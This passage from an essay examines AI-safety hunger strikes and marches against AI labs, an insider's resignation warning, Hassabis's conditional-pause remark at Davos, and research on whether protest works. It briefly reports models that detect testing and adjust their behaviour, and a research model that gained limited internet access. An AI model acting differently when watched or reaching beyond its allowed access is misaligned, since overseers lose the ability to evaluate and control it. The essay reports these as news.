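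*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports the common suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. This suspicion did not apply to the strikers, who had no stake in the companies. Coxon had to show that he had given his up. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

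He still owned shares in OpenAI. His post could have raised their value if the critics are right that frightening talk raises valuations, though it would probably have lowered their value if it led to strict regulation.

Coxon would have forfeited the Anthropic shares whether or not anyone heard about them, whereas strikers fast to be seen. *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, a laboratory test of signaling theory, distinguishes between doing something revealing and later choosing to display it. Coxon told Axios about the shares the day after he posted. Not everyone was convinced of his motives. The Bhutanese quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who called his intervention "sanctimonious doomer posting". In Spence's model, she was suggesting that moral standing had raised V_i. Coxon answered much as Reichstadter had, by pointing to what the companies'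 chief executives had said about extinction.

Coxon had inside knowledge that the strikers lacked. He told Axios that it was now "just a daily fact" of the work that models detect when someone is testing them and take it into account. That is firsthand evidence about how hard these systems are to check. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. This part of his warning was a forecast, and an outsider who understood the incentives could have made it almost as well.

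Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, may have made the most informative statement that week, though he had given up nothing and still worked at the company. He publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes his reply that the company was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. His admission is credible even without a sacrifice because it was unflattering to his own team.

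Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, puts Coxon's post at 159 million views. Within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and that week Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence. An insider's sacrifice does not seem enough to explain all this, because other insiders had also given up good jobs and spoken out, and their posts drew far fewer views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

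The circumstances had changed more than the signal. Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon's account. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI had published its own warnings over the weekend before the post. Lichtenberg also points to growing public hostility to data centers, which at least 71 percent of Americans opposed having nearby. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, agree that public attention to AI risk surged after the post, but they also attribute the surge to calls for a slowdown by the chief executives of frontier AI companies.

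Chance may have played a part too. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones. Someone who had already read Sharma's warning in February therefore learned little about the danger from the 159 million views that Coxon's received.

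## Did the strikes work?

While the London fast was under way, Samin wrote that the strikes "will not work". He said that American media rarely cover hunger strikes widely, and that the strikers were more likely to marginalize their views than to make them mainstream. Trazzi disagreed and thought his protest was already doing good. He pointed to two articles in Business Insider and three interviews he had given in the previous 24 hours, and offered to discuss the question again at the end of the year.

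Neither man set a numerical measure of success, and a protest can achieve some of its aims without achieving others. Samin came closest to a test when he said he would somewhat change his mind if any of the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. The promised look back came on January 8, 2026, when Trazzi (2026), in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, presented a 22-minute documentary as the best follow-up he could give Samin. He mentioned coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and support from DeepMind employees. Because Trazzi was one of the strikers, his film is bound to be sympathetic.

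### Replies, coverage and conversations

Neither company met the strikers' demands or announced a change of policy in response. Stop The AI Race, the protest group that Trazzi went on to organize, complained in 2026 that in February Anthropic had quietly dropped a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

The strikers did much better with the press, and the evidence for this doesn't come only from them. UnHerd lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets that covered them, which is a lot of attention for a handful of people. But most of these outlets write for readers who already follow technology or business, and the two general news organizations that Trazzi named, The Telegraph and Sky News, are British, so Samin's forecast about American coverage held up fairly well. Gazetteer SF, a local news site, later described the attention to Stop AI's protests, including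 the fast at Anthropic, as "scattered", and said the group had struggled to gain traction in the city.

The tone of the coverage was mixed. *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (Murrell, 2025) quotes a Telegraph headline that called the strikers "Anti-AI Doom Prophets". It also quotes Reichstadter's claim that the companies are "trying to kill you and your family", which goes well beyond his usual charge that they were reckless. Murrell accepted that the strikers were willing to suffer for their cause, but wrote that experts doubt AI will wipe out humanity and suggested that biased systems, job losses and cybercrime might be better reasons to protest. She is only one blogger, but she reacted as Samin predicted. The fast persuaded her that the men were serious but didn't make her more worried about extinction.

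Most of the evidence about conversations with employees comes from Trazzi himself. During the fast, he said he had talked with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, a prominent researcher there, who was also vaguely sympathetic. One commenter who had doubted the strikes thought better of them after hearing this. Samin was less impressed, saying that sympathy was to be expected because some people at DeepMind already thought extinction was more likely than Yudkowsky did. He doubted they would do anything differently, but conceded that the strike might prompt them to talk to colleagues.

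That concession matters because Trazzi targeted companies with worried staff partly to start arguments in the office. Still, it is easy for an employee to be friendly to a hunger striker on the way to work. An employee who moved to safety research or pressed Hassabis to make the promise would be better evidence, but Trazzi's summary of the documentary mentions only "internal support".

### Hassabis's answer at Davos

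The most impressive result anyone has linked to the strikes came four months later. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to do the same. "I think so," he said. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who reported that AI safety advocates gave Hassabis "an online ovation". Stop The AI Race pointed out that a conditional pause had been the main request of the DeepMind protest.

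His answer was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but weaker.

| | Trazzi's demand | Hassabis's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A public statement on DeepMind's behalf | A reply to a hypothetical question |
| What DeepMind would do | Halt the development of frontier models | Not stated; Hassabis would probably argue for a pause |
| Who else would have to agree | All the other major AI companies | The other companies, in Chang's question; "the whole world", in his own next remarks |

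The difference in the last row matters most. Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use" unless everyone agreed, at least on minimum standards. Trazzi's condition was that a few companies agree, while Hassabis's would also require agreement among governments that were then on poor terms. Stop The AI Race did not treat the demand as met either. When it announced a second march, it said it would again ask Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a public statement.

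Hassabis had also said something similar long before the hunger strike outside his office. In a March 2022 episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast*, the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry asked him whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause" at any point, and he answered, "Potentially." He said he had always imagined that as AGI came close, it might be best to stop improving the systems' performance and study them in minute detail, perhaps proving things about them mathematically. He wanted the world's best scientists to work on the problem together. At Davos he described much the same idea, with an international laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics center, and said he was already on record about it.

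Hassabis already held this view in 2022, so he would quite likely have given Chang the same answer without Trazzi's strike. His 2022 remark didn't depend on what competitors did, but Chang supplied that condition in her question. The strike may have influenced her question if she had read about the protest or heard the idea from someone who had. Trazzi would then deserve some credit for the answer, even though it didn't mention him. Establishing this would require asking Chang where she got the question, or Hassabis whether the protest had made him think about it. The fact that the answer came after the strike doesn't show that the strike caused it, especially as people had been calling for a pause in AI development since at least 2023.

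Hassabis also made no such statement during the 16 days of fasting, but did so later when a journalist asked, which counts a little against the strike's effectiveness. The strike may have needed time to work, or he may have found it easier to agree once agreeing no longer looked like giving in.

Wright called the answer "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other companies to go along. Samin had objected to the demand itself on the same grounds, since he expected the companies to stop only if the US government told them to. But he granted that a promise would make DeepMind's position known. That may be useful, but only if someone proposes a law requiring a pause. Legislators would presumably like to know whether the companies will fight it, and a chief executive who has publicly favored a pause would find it harder to lobby against one.

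During the strikes, one commenter suggested that if a single chief executive responded, the others would look villainous for staying silent. Samin disagreed and offered to bet on it, though he conceded that a journalist might then put the question to Amodei. Something like this happened at Davos, where Amodei and Hassabis shared a stage. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Amodei said he wished he could slow down too. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him he could just do it, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out. The exchange made Amodei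 look constrained by China rather than villainous.

### From fasting to marching

The strikes' influence is easiest to trace in what the strikers and their supporters did next. Few other people took up fasting, though Callender did more than a year later. It will always be hard to recruit people to give up food for weeks. Pho describes a gap between how urgently AI safety advocates talk and how open they are to drastic measures.

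Marching requires much less sacrifice than fasting. On March 21, 2026, Trazzi and Stop The AI Race led a march from Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They repeated the London demand, this time to every chief executive. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" of protesters, while the news site Decrypt reported 200. Even the lower figure is many times the number who fasted. Campbell's report for local television also quoted Trazzi's reason for marching, which was that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could cause human extinction. Samin had wanted the public to hear this kind of message, and Trazzi conveyed it by marching instead of fasting.

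The organizers expected about 200 people from 13 groups at a second march on July 11. They added China to the list of parties that would have to stop. They also invited back speakers from the March event, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations working on extinction risk from AI. The writer Scott Alexander said that about half the participants came from the AI safety community and half from groups such as opponents of data centers. The marches therefore drew people who probably would never have joined a hunger strike over superintelligence.

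Turnout did not keep growing. On September 17, Stop The AI Race held another march, from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall, and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters. The organizers had called the march at short notice for a Thursday morning, which partly explains the low turnout. But it took place nine days after Coxon's resignation post, when public attention to extinction risk was higher than ever, so that attention was not enough by itself to bring out many people.

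The marchers wanted San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. Reichstadter also appealed to the city government that month by fasting at City Hall. Gazetteer SF reports that Stop AI's organizers, including Wynd Kaufmyn, the first of its members to stand trial in San Francisco over the protests, had begun to shift their focus from company executives to legislators. This is closer to Samin's advice, although he meant the federal government. San Francisco might be able to hinder OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has no power over DeepMind in London, and the companies could move the work elsewhere.

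It is unclear how much of this the 2025 fasts caused. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* treats hunger strikes as one part of a wider turn, over about two years, from quiet work inside companies and governments toward public campaigning. Reichstadter and Stop AI had been blocking doors before September 2025, and Trazzi, who was already making videos about AI risk, might have organized marches anyway. But he made the same demand on the sidewalk in London and at the marches in San Francisco, so the fasts' link to the marches is far more direct than any link to Davos.

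Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 over internal disputes, shortly before his fast. In November, according to UnHerd, a co-founder who thought the group was abandoning its radical message struck its new leader and said he was done with non-violence. He then disappeared, and OpenAI locked down its offices. The group condemned violence and started talking less about doom and more about jobs and surveillance. Nothing connects this episode to the hunger strikes, but it makes the strikes' effect on the movement's reputation harder to isolate.

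### The companies' own slowdowns

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to do small versions of what the strikers wanted. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted in mid-September that Amodei had endorsed slowing down the AI race, and Altman also called for government help in pacing it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, starting on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

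These steps were much smaller than a halt, but the companies took them without waiting for all their competitors. The conditional pause was based on the assumption that no company would do this. The companies cited the behavior and security of their models. The hunger strikers may have contributed a little to the public mood that made such announcements attractive, but Coxon, the employees who signed the July letter, and the companies' own accidents had a more obvious influence on it.

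### Research on the effects of protest

Samin said that a powerful hunger strike needs a just demand, a target who will either give in or look like a villain, a wise strategy and a group of supporters. In *Starving for Change* (2008), probably the largest historical survey of the tactic, Stephen Scanlan, Laurie Cooper Stoll and Kimberly Lumm used news reports to study hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004. A success rate drawn from those reports may not apply to Reichstadter. Newspapers are more likely to cover a strike that is already causing trouble, so small failures are underreported. Many of the strikers were also prisoners, who have leverage over their jailers that an outsider lacks over a company.

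Experiments on public opinion bear more directly on Samin's fear that the strikes would marginalize the cause. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which participants learned about more or less extreme protests by movements including animal rights and anti-abortion campaigns. Participants supported a movement less when its members did things like block highways or vandalize property. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its cause less. The researchers attributed the effect to participants seeing the tactics as immoral and identifying less with the protesters.

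Feinberg and his colleagues counted a protest as extreme if people perceived it as harmful to others or highly disruptive. A hunger strike harms only the striker, and Anthropic's employees could walk past Reichstadter into the building, so his fast might not reduce public support the way extreme protests do. But people may find it hard to identify with someone who starves himself over a danger they have never thought about, in which case Samin would be right for a slightly different reason.

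Even an off-putting protest can help more moderate campaigners. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this "radical flank" effect in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they read about it alongside a group that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. Radical goals alone did not have this effect.

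By analogy, Reichstadter's fast might have made Pause AI, which keeps its protests legal, look more reasonable. One forum commenter worried instead that the publicity would make the public see AI activism as more like Stop AI. Either could happen, but only among people who have heard of both groups. A fast may also be too mild to produce much contrast, since the radical tactics in the experiments included property destruction and violence.

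*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), by Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson, Cathy Rogers and colleagues, is a newer study of a real campaign. The researchers surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and supported it more. The researchers could not randomly assign who heard about the blockade, so something else may explain part of the link. Motorway blockades also received much more national news coverage than the four fasts did, so the finding may not apply to the fasts.

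Michael Dickens, who has reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests, is about 90 percent confident that they work. Some of the best evidence comes from *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), in which Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and colleagues compared American counties where it rained during the Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009, with similar counties that stayed dry. The dry counties had bigger rallies and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Since rain on a given day is close to random, the bigger rallies probably caused the increase in Republican votes.

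Dickens does not think this evidence necessarily applies to hunger strikes, and he says he is very uncertain about whether they work. He was objecting to critics who felt sure the strikes were useless, because people had been just as sure about mass protests and, in his view, were wrong. Politicians can see from a big rally how many voters care, but a fast shows how much one person cares, and Anthropic doesn't need anyone's vote. The rally studies are therefore a better guide to Trazzi's marches than to his fast, though a crowd of 200 is tiny compared with the Tea Party rallies. Researchers could test the effect of a fast fairly cheaply by showing some people a news report about Reichstadter and others a report about an ordinary march with the same demand, then asking both groups how dangerous they think AI is.
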